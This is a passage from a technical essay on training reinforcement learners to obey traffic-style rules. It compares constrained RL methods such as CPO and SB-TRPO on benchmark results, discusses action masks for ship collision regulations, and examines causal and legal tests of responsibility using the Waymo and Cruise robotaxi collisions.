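Here $\pi_k$ is the current policy, and $V_r^\pi$ and $V_c^\pi$ are the expected discounted totals of reward and cost. The last condition defines the *trust region*, the set of policies close enough to the current one that data from the current policy is a reliable guide to them. $\bar{D}_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the action probabilities change, averaged over the states the learner visits. With the common cap of 0.01, one update could raise a car's probability of braking from 90% to about 94%, if the change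 were the same in every state.

CPO cannot solve this problem exactly, so it uses data from recent episodes to estimate which direction of change would raise reward fastest and which would lower cost fastest. It then finds the best permitted step and shortens it if necessary. If no policy in the trust region meets the limit, CPO takes a recovery step that ignores reward and reduces cost as much as possible.

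With a zero limit, recovery can last for most of training and can teach the learner to avoid breaches by avoiding the task. *SB-TRPO* proves this with a small decision problem, which can be restated in terms of driving. A car earns a point by taking the main road, where it can either speed or keep to the speed limit. The best policy is to take the main road and keep to the speed limit. An untrained car takes the main road half the time and sometimes speeds on it. It could eliminate the breaches either by slowing down there or by staying off the main road. As long as any chance of speeding remains, each extra visit to the main road adds to the expected cost, so CPO never makes such visits more likely. The car can therefore never earn more than half of the available reward.

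### Speed limits for simulated robots

The best-known tests of these methods on speed limits use six simulated robots, including a four-legged Ant, a one-legged Hopper and a Swimmer. Each earns more reward by moving faster. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* documentation, the designers trained each robot with ordinary PPO for a million steps, then set the limit at half the top speed it reached. Each step above the limit counts as one violation, however large the excess. For the Swimmer, only forward speed counts, because it has to wriggle sideways to move.

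These limits reflect how fast an unconstrained learner can go, not any danger at those speeds. Between the first version of the tasks and the next, the Hopper's limit rose from 0.37 to 0.74 and the Humanoid's fell from 2.35 to 1.41, so results from different versions are not comparable.

Ji and colleagues trained nine single-robot algorithms on these tasks with a cost limit of 25. Three of them appear here:

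| Robot | PPO: reward | PPO: steps over the limit | PPO-Lagrangian: reward | PPO-Lagrangian: steps over | CPO: reward | CPO: steps over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,900 | 943.6 | 3,222 | 5.4 | 3,117 | 14.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,014 | 933.2 | 3,025 | 0.0 | 2,738 | 5.7 |
| Hopper | 2,378 | 543.1 | 1,348 | 22.3 | 1,713 | 12.1 |
| Humanoid | 9,118 | 959.8 | 6,587 | 19.0 | 6,486 | 0.2 |
| Swimmer | 121 | 171.2 | 68 | 27.7 | 61 | 20.5 |
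| Walker2d | 6,312 | 899.8 | 2,757 | 4.9 | 2,441 | 20.2 |

Without a constraint, the Ant spent about 944 of its 1,000 steps over the limit. PPO-Lagrangian cut this to about five, and the reward fell by 45%. Most of that loss probably comes from the rule and not from the training method, since a robot that earns reward for speed can hardly keep much more than half of it at half the speed. (The Humanoid keeps 72%, presumably because it also earns reward for staying upright.)

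These results are strong evidence that training can teach a speed limit, but weaker evidence that the trained agent obeys it. An agent that exceeds the limit on five steps per episode still breaks it, and the Swimmer agent trained with PPO-Lagrangian exceeded even the cost limit of 25.

The same algorithms did much worse when the rule concerned contact with things around the robot. In the button tasks, the benchmark's closest match to driving among pedestrians, a robot must press a series of buttons while objects called gremlins move about. On the easier version with a wheeled robot, PPO earned a reward of 15.7 at a cost of 399. None of the eight constrained algorithms earned more than 1.3, and only two kept their cost below 25. In another task, a four-legged robot called Doggo had to reach goals among many hazards. All eight kept well within the cost limit there, but in effect they did so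 by not doing the task, since none earned more than 0.3, compared with PPO's 42.

### SB-TRPO

Researchers in Singapore and at Sony posted SB-TRPO in December 2025 and later revised it. The name stands for safety-biased trust region policy optimisation. It aims for zero cost but, unlike CPO, does not insist on the fastest possible route there. Let $c_k^*$ be the lowest expected cost of any policy in the trust region. Each update must achieve a fixed fraction $\beta$ of the possible reduction, and may use the remaining freedom to raise reward:

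$$V_c^{\pi} \le V_c^{\pi_k} - \beta\,\big(V_c^{\pi_k} - c_k^*\big).$$

If the present cost is 40 and the best reachable cost is 30, $\beta = 0.75$ requires a cost of 32.5 or less. With $\beta = 1$, the rule becomes the same as CPO's, including its recovery steps. In the main-road example, a smaller $\beta$ lets the car improve its driving on the main road without first having to avoid that road.

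In practice, the algorithm calculates two steps, one that would raise reward most and one that would cut cost most, and mixes them. It puts just enough weight on the second to meet the required reduction. Suppose the reward step would raise the cost by 2 and the safety step would lower it by 10. To achieve a reduction of 7.5, the weight $\mu$ on the safety step must satisfy

$$2(1-\mu) - 10\mu \le -7.5, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mu \ge 9.5/12 \approx 0.79.$$

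*SB-TRPO* proves that the exact version of this update converges to the lowest possible cost in any problem with finitely many states and actions and, if $\beta$ is below 1, to the highest reward available at that cost. The practical version has a weaker guarantee: a small enough step lowers the cost, and it doesn't reduce reward as long as the two directions don't conflict. This guarantee assumes that both directions are known exactly, but real training only estimates them.

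The paper also measures safety in a way that suits a ban. Its *safety probability* is the share of episodes with no breach at all. Its *safe reward* is the average reward after every episode with a breach has counted as zero. All the methods below trained for 20 million steps, and CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had a cost limit of zero. Each cell gives the safety probability followed by the safe reward:

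| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit, Hopper | 1.00; 860 | 1.00; 880 | 0.58; 510 |
| Speed limit, Swimmer | 0.98; 48 | 0.99; –3.8 | 0.57; 18 |
| Circling inside a boundary, Car | 0.99; 7.5 | 0.99; 0.96 | 0.86; 7.5 |
| Pushing a box past hazards, Point | 0.79; 0.33 | 0.77; –1.2 | 0.59; –0.29 |
| Pushing a box past hazards, Car | 0.71; 0.38 | 0.93; –1.3 | 0.65; –0.13 |
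| Reaching a goal past hazards, Point | 0.68; 1.6 | 0.86; –1.3 | 0.47; 1.3 |
| Reaching a goal past hazards, Car | 0.66; 1.4 | 0.82; –0.73 | 0.45; 1.2 |

SB-TRPO kept the speed limit in 98% to 100% of episodes but avoided all hazards in only 66% to 68% of the goal episodes. CPO was safer in the goal episodes, mostly because it made no progress toward the goal. Its reward was negative, and in recordings its robot stayed away from the area containing the goal and hazards. On the Hopper, CPO did about as well as SB-TRPO, and FOCOPS, a related method, earned a safe reward of 970 with no breaches. The results vary too much between training runs for these differences on the Hopper to mean much.

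The difference between restricting speed and restricting position does not fully explain the gap between the speed and goal tasks. The circling task forbids the robot to be outside a boundary, much as a no-fly zone forbids a drone to be inside one, and SB-TRPO kept that rule 99% of the time. But the boundary consists of a few straight walls, whereas the goal tasks put many obstacles in the robot's way. *SB-TRPO* attributes the difficulty of the goal tasks to their sparse cost signal. A robot that misses a hazard by a centimetre gets the same cost as one that misses it by a metre, so most episodes contain little information about danger. The contact condition for pedestrians has the same weakness. By contrast, an unconstrained robot in a speed task soon has plenty of examples because it breaks the rule often, on about 171 steps per episode for the Swimmer and 543 for the Hopper in Ji and colleagues'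 tests.

The goal results also show that an average can mislead. SB-TRPO's average cost there was 18, below the customary limit of 25, but about a third of the episodes contained breaches, and the cost of those episodes must have averaged more than 50.

Safe reward also has a weakness, because it counts an episode with a breach as worthless rather than harmful. A variant of SB-TRPO that uses a neural network to estimate future returns earned a safe reward of 5.9 in the Car's goal task, four times the figure in the table, although only 40% of its episodes were free of breaches. Increasing $\beta$ from 0.75 to 0.8 raised the share of breach-free episodes to 62% but cut the safe reward to 2.3. So $\beta$ controls the trade-off between safety and reward, and somebody still has to choose its value.

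### What a looser limit does

CPO and the Lagrangian methods were not built for a limit of zero, so a fair test should also give them a positive one. *SB-TRPO* reran four of them with a limit of 15. Besides CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian (a price on cost combined with a trust region), these were RCPO, an early Lagrangian method, and C-TRPO, which reshapes CPO's trust region so that it contains only safe policies. The share of episodes without a breach changed as follows:

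| Method | Car circling, limit 0 → 15 | Point reaching a goal, limit 0 → 15 | Swimmer speed limit, limit 0 → 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.99 → 0.54 | 0.86 → 0.69 | 0.99 → 0.001 |
| C-TRPO | 0.97 → 0.69 | 0.88 → 0.66 | 0.97 → 0.009 |
| RCPO | 0.90 → 0.61 | 0.85 → 0.71 | 0.67 → 0.00 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.81 → 0.44 | 0.79 → 0.82 | 0.33 → 0.00 |

The results are most striking for the Swimmer, where learners allowed to break the rule on 15 steps in 1,000 used that allowance in practically every episode, as one would expect when speed earns reward. The 1.5% allowance took CPO from keeping the rule throughout nearly every episode to almost never doing so, which makes it nearly useless to someone who cares whether each trip was lawful.

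*SB-TRPO* concludes that the looser limit reduced safety on the easier tasks without much improvement in reward, but some of its figures for the circling task do not fit this. CPO's safe reward there rose from about 1 to 8.3 and C-TRPO's from 0.5 to 11, both above SB-TRPO's 7.5, though with far more breaches. With a limit of 15, RCPO reached a safety probability of 0.71 and a safe reward of 1.0 on the Point's goal task, close to SB-TRPO's 0.68 and 1.6. Some of SB-TRPO's advantage over these methods on the hazard tasks therefore comes from holding them to a limit they handle poorly. The advantage is much clearer on speed limits and boundaries, where a limit of zero is realistic.

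### Taking forbidden actions away

Under the methods so far, the learner can break the rule but gains nothing by doing so. An action mask instead removes, before the learner chooses, every action that would lead to a breach. Masks are closely related to the shields described earlier, which find the permitted actions by solving a game against the environment. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, distinguish two other ways to enforce a rule at the moment of action. A system can replace an unsafe action with a safe one, or project it, which means changing it to a nearby safe action, such as a lighter press on the accelerator.

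A mask for a speed limit needs little more than a model of how the car accelerates. In the example from the first section, a light press on the accelerator at 29 mph led to 31 mph with probability 0.2. A strict mask removes that action because one of its possible results is forbidden, so the car has to stay a little below the limit. A mask that removed only actions with a breach probability above 0.25 would allow it. The car could then speed often, since a small risk at each step adds up over a thousand steps.

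Krasowski and Althoff built a mask from a much harder body of law, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. Many of these rules govern what a ship does rather than what state it is in. For example, a ship that meets another head-on must turn right, and a ship with the right of way must hold its course and speed. The learner controls a simulated 175-metre container ship and has 49 actions, nearly all of which combine an acceleration with a turning rate.

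The mask depends on which rule applies. Krasowski and Althoff wrote the rules in temporal logic and then turned them into a chart with six settings, much like the automata that handle sequences:

- If there is no risk of collision, every ordinary action is available.
- If the ship must hold its course, only one action remains, with no turn and no change of speed.
- If the ship must give way because it is crossing, overtaking or meeting another head-on, the program searches for manoeuvres that begin with a turn of at least 20 degrees, large enough for the other crew to notice. It assumes that the other ship will carry on as before, and keeps only the turns that avoid a collision and leave the ships on safe courses.
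- If the other ship could, within three minutes, reach the water that the learner's ship is heading for, an emergency controller takes over.

The learner loses half a point whenever it triggers the emergency controller, which gives it an incentive to avoid situations where the controller is needed. Without such a penalty, a learner can end up relying entirely on the shield to keep the rule, as happened with the hopping robot in the previous section.

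The experiment compared the masked learner with two unmasked ones. One received a penalty for collisions, and the other also received a penalty designed to reflect the collision regulations. Each kind of learner trained for three million steps with ten random seeds, on encounters that Krasowski and Althoff constructed because dangerous ones are rare in recorded traffic. The masked learner never collided or broke the formalised rules, during training or afterwards, and it usually reached its goal. The other two often broke the rules and collided even after training. Penalties can teach a rule about conduct to some extent, but in this experiment they were far less effective than forbidding actions outright.

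The proof behind the mask assumes two ships in open water and perfect measurements of the other ship. With three ships, the regulations can require one to hold its course for the second and turn away from the third, which leaves it no lawful action. The proof also does not show that the emergency manoeuvres prevent collisions, although none occurred in the tests. The regulations require a ship to minimise risk in an emergency but do not specify how, so Krasowski and Althoff designed three manoeuvres that seemed sensible: turning through 90 degrees, speeding up, and steering behind the other ship.

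### Choosing a method for a given rule

A mask or shield is the natural choice for a speed limit because the car's speed depends mainly on its own actions, a simple model predicts the next speed well, and the mask works from the start of training. The prediction needs to extend further ahead only when a lower limit is coming, so that the car starts braking in time. The recovery-based shield described earlier kept two simulated cars within a fixed limit with almost no loss of reward.

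Without a good enough model, training for zero cost is the next best option. But a safety probability of 0.98 would still mean speeding on one trip in 50, or 2,000 trips a day for a fleet that makes 100,000. How far such a figure can be trusted depends on the number of test episodes. *SB-TRPO* itself recommends adding safeguards when the learner is deployed.

The probability condition suits a no-fly zone in windy country better than an absolute ban does, because no airborne drone is certain to stay out if gusts have no upper limit. A cap of one breach in 10,000 flights is achievable, and an aviation authority could debate the number openly. The designer can still mask actions that would take the drone into the zone in calm air.

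Contact with pedestrians is the hardest case for all of these methods, because the cost signal is sparse and no policy can guarantee zero contact. A mask can enforce a lower speed where pavements are hidden from view. Some collisions will still be possible, and capping their average number is a poor target if a touch at walking pace counts the same as a fatal impact.

That leaves few state restrictions for which a cap on average cost is right in principle. *SB-TRPO* describes such a cap as appropriate for things like battery use and wear, where some cost is acceptable and only the total matters. These caps are also popular for a practical reason. As Wachi and colleagues note, the easiest way to start is with an existing software library, and the algorithms in those libraries mostly limit total cost, either on average or in each episode. A designer who uses one of these algorithms also adopts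 its interpretation of the law, perhaps without noticing.

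## Deciding whether the learner caused the forbidden state

The training methods in the previous section do not depend on how the learner entered a forbidden state. That works for a speed limit, but judging whether the learner violated a caused state restriction also requires a test of causation. Several tests exist, and they can give different results for the same event. Most require the judge to decide what the learner should have done instead, and that decision often determines the verdict.

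### Two conditions for a breach

For Ashton, a learner breaches a caused state restriction when the restricted state occurs and the learner's actions foreseeably caused it. A drone breaks a law against *bringing* a drone over a volcano if it steers itself there, but not if a freak gust carries it there. After a market panic, the regulator has to separate the algorithm whose orders started it from the many that happened to be trading at the time. If a passenger in an automated car dies of a heart attack on the way to work, the state of having a dead passenger in the car has occurred, but the car did not cause it.

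Ashton distinguishes predictive causality from actual causality. A learner choosing an action needs predictions, such as the chance that hovering near the crater will end with the drone above it. An investigator starts with the drone already above the crater and asks whether the hovering caused that. This is harder because it requires a comparison with something that never happened.

### Structural causal models

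Both tasks can use a structural causal model, a set of equations that record what depends directly on what. In the preprint, Ashton gives the usual definition. Each variable $X_i$ has an equation

$$X_i = f_i(\text{pa}(X_i),\, U_i),$$

where $\text{pa}(X_i)$ are its direct causes (its "parents") and $U_i$ is background noise, meaning everything that affects $X_i$ from outside the model. An *intervention*, written $do(X_i = x)$, deletes the equation for $X_i$ and sets the variable to $x$. It differs from merely observing that $X_i = x$. Drones that land early probably do so on windy days, so a record of past flights might link landing with accidents, even if landing prevents them.

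For example, a drone is hovering 60 metres up and 90 metres upwind of a crater. Its top airspeed is 15 m/s. The wind rises to 18 m/s for 40 seconds, and the drone drifts 120 metres and ends up over the crater. To find out whether staying airborne made the difference, an investigator goes through three steps:

1. Work out the background conditions from the record. The drone flew at full power and still lost 3 metres a second, so the wind was 18 m/s.
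2. Change the action. Replace "stay airborne" with "start landing as soon as the wind reaches 18 m/s".
3. Run the equations again with the same wind. At 3 m/s the descent takes 20 seconds, during which the drone drifts 60 metres, so it lands 30 metres short of the crater.

Staying airborne was therefore a *but-for cause*, meaning that the outcome would not have happened without it. If the drone had been hovering only 50 metres from the crater, landing would not have kept it out, so the failure to land would not have been a but-for cause. Instead, the decision to hover so close would have been a but-for cause.

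A learner that doesn't take one action has to take another. To judge what would have happened "without" the learner's actions, an assessor therefore has to choose what it would have done instead. This reference behaviour is called the *default policy*. Here it was landing at once, but it could have been hovering on the far side of the valley or never taking off.

### When the but-for test fails

The but-for test counts too many things as causes. The wind was a but-for cause of the drone's position, but so were the drone's launch and its manufacture. The test can also miss obvious causes in cases of overdetermination and pre-emption. Ashton mentions both as difficulties for any account of actual causality.

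An outcome is overdetermined when each of two causes is enough to produce it. Suppose the learner's car and another car stop one behind the other in a single-lane street, and an ambulance can't get through. The ambulance would still have been blocked if only one of the cars had been there, so under the but-for test, neither car caused the blockage.

In pre-emption, one cause acts before another can. Suppose a pedestrian is crossing a one-way street with two lanes. The learner's car, in the near lane, fails to brake and knocks her down. A second car, in the far lane, was not braking either and would have hit her a second later. If the learner had braked, the second car would still have hit her, so under the but-for test the learner is not a cause, even though it ran her over.

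Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repaired the test by letting the investigator hold some facts fixed. The pedestrian example needs five variables, each of which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. $L$ records whether the learner fails to brake, and $B$ whether the second car fails to brake. $H_L$ and $H_B$ record which car hits her, and $H$ whether either does:

$$H_L = L, \qquad H_B = B \text{ and not } H_L, \qquad H = H_L \text{ or } H_B.$$

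In the version in Halpern's 2016 book, to which Ashton refers, an action is a cause if changing it would have prevented the outcome while some other variables kept the values they actually had. In the example, the second car did not hit her, so the investigator may keep $H_B$ at 0:

| Case | $H_L$ | $H_B$ | $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Learner brakes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Learner brakes, and $H_B$ stays at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
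| Second car brakes | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The third row shows that the learner's failure to brake is a cause. No such row exists for the second car, because the learner hits the pedestrian whatever the second car does. A cause must also contain nothing that the investigator could leave out, which excludes irrelevant details.

The ambulance example has no intermediate variable like $H_B$ to hold fixed, so under this version neither car alone is a cause, but the two together are, and each is part of that cause. An earlier version counts each car as a cause because it also lets the investigator suppose the other car is out of the way. Similarly, in the market example, if sales of a million shares would make the market disorderly and two algorithms each sell 1.2 million, neither is a but-for cause. But the British rule also covers contributing to disorder, and being part of a cause seems a reasonable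 reading of "contribute".

The repaired test depends heavily on which variables the model includes. If an investigator leaves out $H_L$ and $H_B$ and writes only "$H = L$ or $B$", the pedestrian case has the same equation as the ambulance case, and the learner counts as only part of a cause instead of the cause, even though the facts are the same. This is easy to fix for collisions, because cameras usually show which car hit the pedestrian. In a market, where thousands of orders affect one price, investigators could disagree for a long time about which intermediate steps to include.

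### Causation, foreseeability and fault

A cause need not be foreseeable. In *Berry v Sugar Notch Borough*, a Pennsylvania case from 1899, a tram was exceeding the local speed limit in a storm when a tree fell on it. Had the driver gone more slowly, the tram would not have been under the tree at that moment, so the speeding was a but-for cause. The court held that it did not matter, because the same thing could as easily have happened to a slow tram. In the notation above, with $O$ for the accident,

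$$P(O \mid do(\text{fast})) \approx P(O \mid do(\text{slow})).$$

Before the event, speeding did not make the accident more likely. A foreseeability test therefore has to use what was predictable when the learner acted, whereas a but-for test uses everything the investigator knows afterwards.

Ashton describes two ways to judge foreseeability. A subjective test asks what the accused expected. This test is hard to apply to many learners because "model-free" reinforcement learning methods, such as PPO, train a policy without explicitly predicting the next state. Such a learner may estimate future cost, but an estimate of 0.3 could mean either a likely scrape or an unlikely death. An objective test asks an outsider to judge how probable the outcome was, given the action. Ashton points out that a learner judged by an accurate model of the world gains no legal advantage from having a distorted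 one.

There is no agreed probability above which an outcome counts as foreseeable, and the scale of operation makes it harder to choose one. A collision with a probability of one in 100,000 per trip is remote for a single driver, but the operator of a fleet that makes 100,000 trips a day should expect an average of one a day. Since the cars all run the same software, it would be odd to call the collision foreseeable for the operator but not for each car. However, the law has mostly dealt with drivers one at a time.

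Fault differs from causation because it requires the accused to have fallen below a standard of conduct. In *R v Hughes* (2013), an oncoming driver who had taken heroin veered across the road, hit Hughes's camper van and died. Hughes was driving properly but had no insurance, and the prosecution charged him with causing death by driving while uninsured. The van's presence on the road was a but-for cause of the death. The UK Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because Hughes's driving had to involve some fault that contributed to the death. A driver can also be at fault without causing any harm, for example by running a red light at an empty junction.

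Ashton returned to these distinctions in a 2022 paper about side effects, the unwanted results of an algorithm's pursuit of its objective. Ashton argues that identifying a side effect first requires knowing the algorithm's purpose and mapping the relevant causes in a graph. Culpability then follows the US Model Penal Code's grades of purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Suppose a trading algorithm sells heavily and the price collapses. If it sold in order to buy the shares back at a lower price, the collapse lies on the path from its action to its goal. The collapse is then a means rather than a side effect, and the culpability looks like purpose. If the algorithm sold only to leave the market, the collapse lies on a side branch, and the culpability may be recklessness or less, even though the damage to other traders is the same.

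This approach assumes that someone can establish the purpose of a trained policy. The reward function is good evidence of what the designers wanted but weaker evidence of what the policy does. Byrd's profit-seeking learner, for example, learned to spoof.

### Responsibility-sensitive safety

Mobileye's framework for automated cars, responsibility-sensitive safety, avoids most of these difficulties because it does not require anyone to work out what would otherwise have happened. It defines in advance what each road user must do in a dangerous situation, called the *proper response*, and assigns responsibility for a collision to whoever failed to do it.

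For two cars in the same lane, the situation becomes dangerous when the gap falls below

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a_{\text{acc}}\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}.$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the response time. The formula covers the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at $a_{\text{acc}}$ until it responds and then brakes at only $b_{\min}$, while the front car brakes at $b_{\max}$. With both cars at 30 mph, a response time of 0.5 seconds, $a_{\text{acc}}$ of 2 m/s², $b_{\min}$ of 4 m/s² and $b_{\max}$ of 8 m/s², the gap has to be at least about 22 metres. Once the gap is smaller than the formula's minimum, the rear car's proper response is to accelerate no harder than $a_{\text{acc}}$ during the response time and then to brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder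 until the gap is safe again.

Suppose the learner has been following ten metres behind another car for a minute. The other car brakes at 7 m/s² for a cat, and the learner hits the car. Both the braking and the short gap are but-for causes of the collision. Under the framework, the learner alone is responsible, because the front car braked within the assumed braking limit and the learner had not restored a safe gap. If the front car had instead cut in ten metres ahead of the learner half a second before braking, it would have created the danger itself and left the learner no time to respond.

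The framework has similar rules for sideways movement and right of way. If everybody follows all the rules and the assumed values are right, cars can't collide in the model. An investigator can check compliance from a log of positions and speeds, which makes the test far easier to automate than Halpern and Pearl's. Much of the hard judgement is in choosing $\rho$, $b_{\min}$ and $b_{\max}$, because these constants determine who is to blame. A regulator who raised the response time $\rho$ from 0.5 seconds to one second would shift responsibility towards following drivers in many crashes.

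The framework can fail to identify a clearly responsible party when a car hits a pedestrian who was hidden from view. It requires cars to be careful where visibility is limited, and a designer can make this precise by assuming a top speed for anyone who might step out. If a child runs out faster than that, the car may hit the child even though it responded properly, slowing as required and braking as soon as the child appeared. The child did not respond properly, but few people would hold a seven-year-old responsible in the way they would a driver who cut in. Someone might attribute the collision to the van that blocked the view or the engineer who chose the assumed speed, but the rules for two road users do not cover either of them.

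### Measuring how far one party limits another

Some researchers measure causal responsibility by degree. A group at Delft University of Technology proposed *feasible action-space reduction* in 2023, for simple grid worlds, and extended it in 2025 to continuous movement, with tests on typical conflicts over road space. The measure compares how many safe actions one road user had left with how many there would have been if the other had made a reference move. Leaving aside a small constant that prevents division by zero, the responsibility of party $i$ towards party $j$ is

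$$F_{i \to j} = \frac{n_j(\text{reference}) - n_j(\text{actual})}{n_j(\text{reference})}.$$

Suppose a cyclist would have ten safe combinations of speed and steering if a car stayed in its lane. The car drifts towards the kerb and leaves only three, so the car's score is $(10-3)/10 = 0.7$. A score of 1 means the car left the cyclist no safe action. A negative score means it left more safe actions than the reference move, here staying in its lane, would have. In continuous movement there are too many actions to count, so the score uses the size of the safe region instead.

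The measure gives a car that squeezes a cyclist the same score whether or not the cyclist escapes, so a learner could use it while choosing actions as well as after an accident. It is better understood as a measure of influence than of blame, because a fire engine scores highly when it rightly forces cars to the side of the road. The formula also weighs all safe actions equally, although losing the option to brake gently matters more than losing one of several ways to swerve. Overdetermination remains a problem too, because the formula changes only one party's move at a time. If either the learner's car or the other car had been elsewhere, the remaining car would still have blocked the ambulance, so both score zero.

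### Santa Monica, January 2026

Two real collisions illustrate how these tests work. They are not evidence about reinforcement learning, because the public records do not trace either collision to the software's training.

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign blame, published preliminary findings in March in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car had turned left at a stop sign and was travelling at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, walked around its front and crossed quickly behind a Chevrolet Suburban, into the robotaxi's path. The car braked but still hit her, near its front right headlight. She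 reported minor injuries.

The other accounts differ in details. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the road safety regulator NHTSA describes the vehicle that hid the child as double-parked rather than queuing. Axios reported in *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* that police said she was outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard.

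The car was within the 25 mph speed limit when it hit her, but it had left a 15 mph zone only about 40 feet earlier. Santa Monica Next, in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, infers that the car had probably been speeding moments before. The NTSB does not say so, and it doesn't follow from the published numbers. If the car braked at 8 m/s², it began braking about 10 feet before the impact, which left some 30 feet after the 15 mph zone in which to gain speed. Going from 15 to 17 mph over that distance takes a gentle acceleration of only about 0.7 m/s². A simple state restriction on speed therefore does little to settle this case, and most of the argument is about causation.

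The speed at impact comes from Waymo. In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the company says that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. It presents the difference as a safety benefit. A copy of Waymo's crash report to the regulator, in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), lists 6 mph. The NTSB's preliminary account gives no impact speed.

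These figures are enough for a rough comparison with other default policies. Under constant braking, the square of the speed falls by the same amount over the same distance. Between 17 and 6 mph it fell by $17^2 - 6^2 = 253$. A car that started braking at the same place from speed $v$, in miles per hour, would therefore have hit the girl at

$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 253},$$

and would have stopped short if $v$ was at or below $\sqrt{253} \approx 15.9$ mph. The speed at impact was somewhat under 6, which would raise the threshold slightly.

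For Waymo's human, the drop is only $17^2 - 14^2 = 93$. If the human brakes as hard as the car, the missing 160 represents distance covered while still reacting, and at another speed it becomes $160v/17$. The table applies these two rules:

| Default policy | Speed when the girl appears | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| The robotaxi, according to Waymo | 17 mph | just under 6 mph |
| The same car at the lower limit nearby | 15 mph | no impact |
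| The same car at the limit that applied | 25 mph | about 19 mph |
| Waymo's attentive human | 17 mph | 14 mph |
| The same human at the lower limit nearby | 15 mph | about 11 mph |
| The same human, driving very cautiously | 11 mph | no impact |

The robotaxi reduced the harm compared with the attentive human at 17 mph. It also caused the collision if the comparison is with the same robotaxi at 15 mph, because driving 2 mph slower would have prevented it. Both statements can be true, and neither alone is enough to decide which comparison a judge should use.

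The arithmetic is rough, partly because it puts every car in the same place when the girl appears. A car that had driven faster all morning would already have gone past, as a faster tram would have in Sugar Notch. The 15.9 mph threshold may also be too low. The queue was on the robotaxi's left and the impact was near its right headlight, so the girl had crossed most of the car's width. A car that arrived a fraction of a second later might have missed her without stopping.

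Waymo's comparison fixes the human driver's response time as well as the position. The 14 mph figure came from the company's older model of human driving, according to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026). That model, NIEON, represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that Waymo chooses the driver's response time, and that changing it is like choosing a different percentile of human drivers. In the example, halving the human's extra delay would lower the impact speed from 14 mph to about 11 mph.

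More importantly, a comparison that starts when the danger appears takes the approach speed as given. NHTSA is investigating the period before that, to determine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. It mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, all of which bear on whether the danger was foreseeable. A child is unlikely to step out from behind one particular vehicle, but the crossing guard was there because a child might step out somewhere on that street at 8:30 on a school morning.

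In June 2026 Waymo introduced ReD, a model that could in principle address this. Waymo (2026) says that ReD can represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict, as well as one who reacts at the last second. It builds on *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience in which people act to reduce surprise. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) describes a model of this kind that accumulates evidence of danger over time before selecting a manoeuvre, and tests it in three scenarios. ReD might show that a driver who anticipates would have passed the queue at 12 mph, which would make the robotaxi look worse, or that careful people drive past queues at 17 mph. Waymo's announcement gives no new figure for Santa Monica.

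Responsibility-sensitive safety would also judge the car's behaviour separately before and after the girl became visible. Once she was visible, the car braked hard, and there is no public evidence that it responded late. Whether it was careful enough before then depends on how fast a hidden child is assumed to move. The earlier stopping formula, with the slower of its two sets of assumptions, allows only 9 mph when a pedestrian may appear five metres ahead.

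Neither agency appears to have reached a conclusion. The NTSB wrote in March 2026 that every aspect of the crash remained under investigation, and both investigations were still open in June, according to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans*. A Reuters report carried by The Straits Times in November, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), mentioned NHTSA's January investigation without indicating that it had closed. NHTSA had asked Waymo what caused or contributed to the crash and how its cars determine the speed limit in school zones, but the answers are blank in the public copy of the company's reply. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) goes further than either agency by listing the crash among those in which a driverless car was at fault.

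### San Francisco, October 2023

A collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 is easier to judge, at least in part. A human driver struck a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Under a contact condition, $d(s) = 0$, the event is one continuous breach from the first touch to the end, but a causal test has to consider its parts separately. The human driver was a but-for cause of the whole event, since without the first impact the woman would not have been in front of the robotaxi. Whether the robotaxi caused its own initial impact depends on the default policy, as in Santa Monica, because a car that slowed when it saw someone in the next lane might have stopped in time. The dragging is different because it followed a new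 decision by the robotaxi's software, and the car would not have dragged her if it had stayed where it was.

The two tests of foreseeability also give different results in this case. Cruise later said in a recall notice that the software had misclassified the frontal impact as a side impact and had therefore moved the car out of traffic. On a subjective test, the system did not predict that it would drag anyone, because it had no representation of a person under the car. On an objective test, anyone who knew that the car had just hit a pedestrian would have foreseen serious harm from driving on. An alert human driver, a cautious one and a passenger with an emergency stop button would all have kept the car still until someone had looked underneath.

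## Penalising the learner only for breaches it caused

Designers can use a default policy during training as well as to judge an accident afterwards. Vaskov and colleagues replay each situation in a simulator with a default policy in control, and penalise the learner only for the part of a breach that the default would have avoided. The learner then receives no penalty for an unavoidable collision, so such collisions no longer push the penalty weight towards infinity. But the designer has to choose the default before training starts, and the learner's behaviour depends heavily on that choice.

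### The formula

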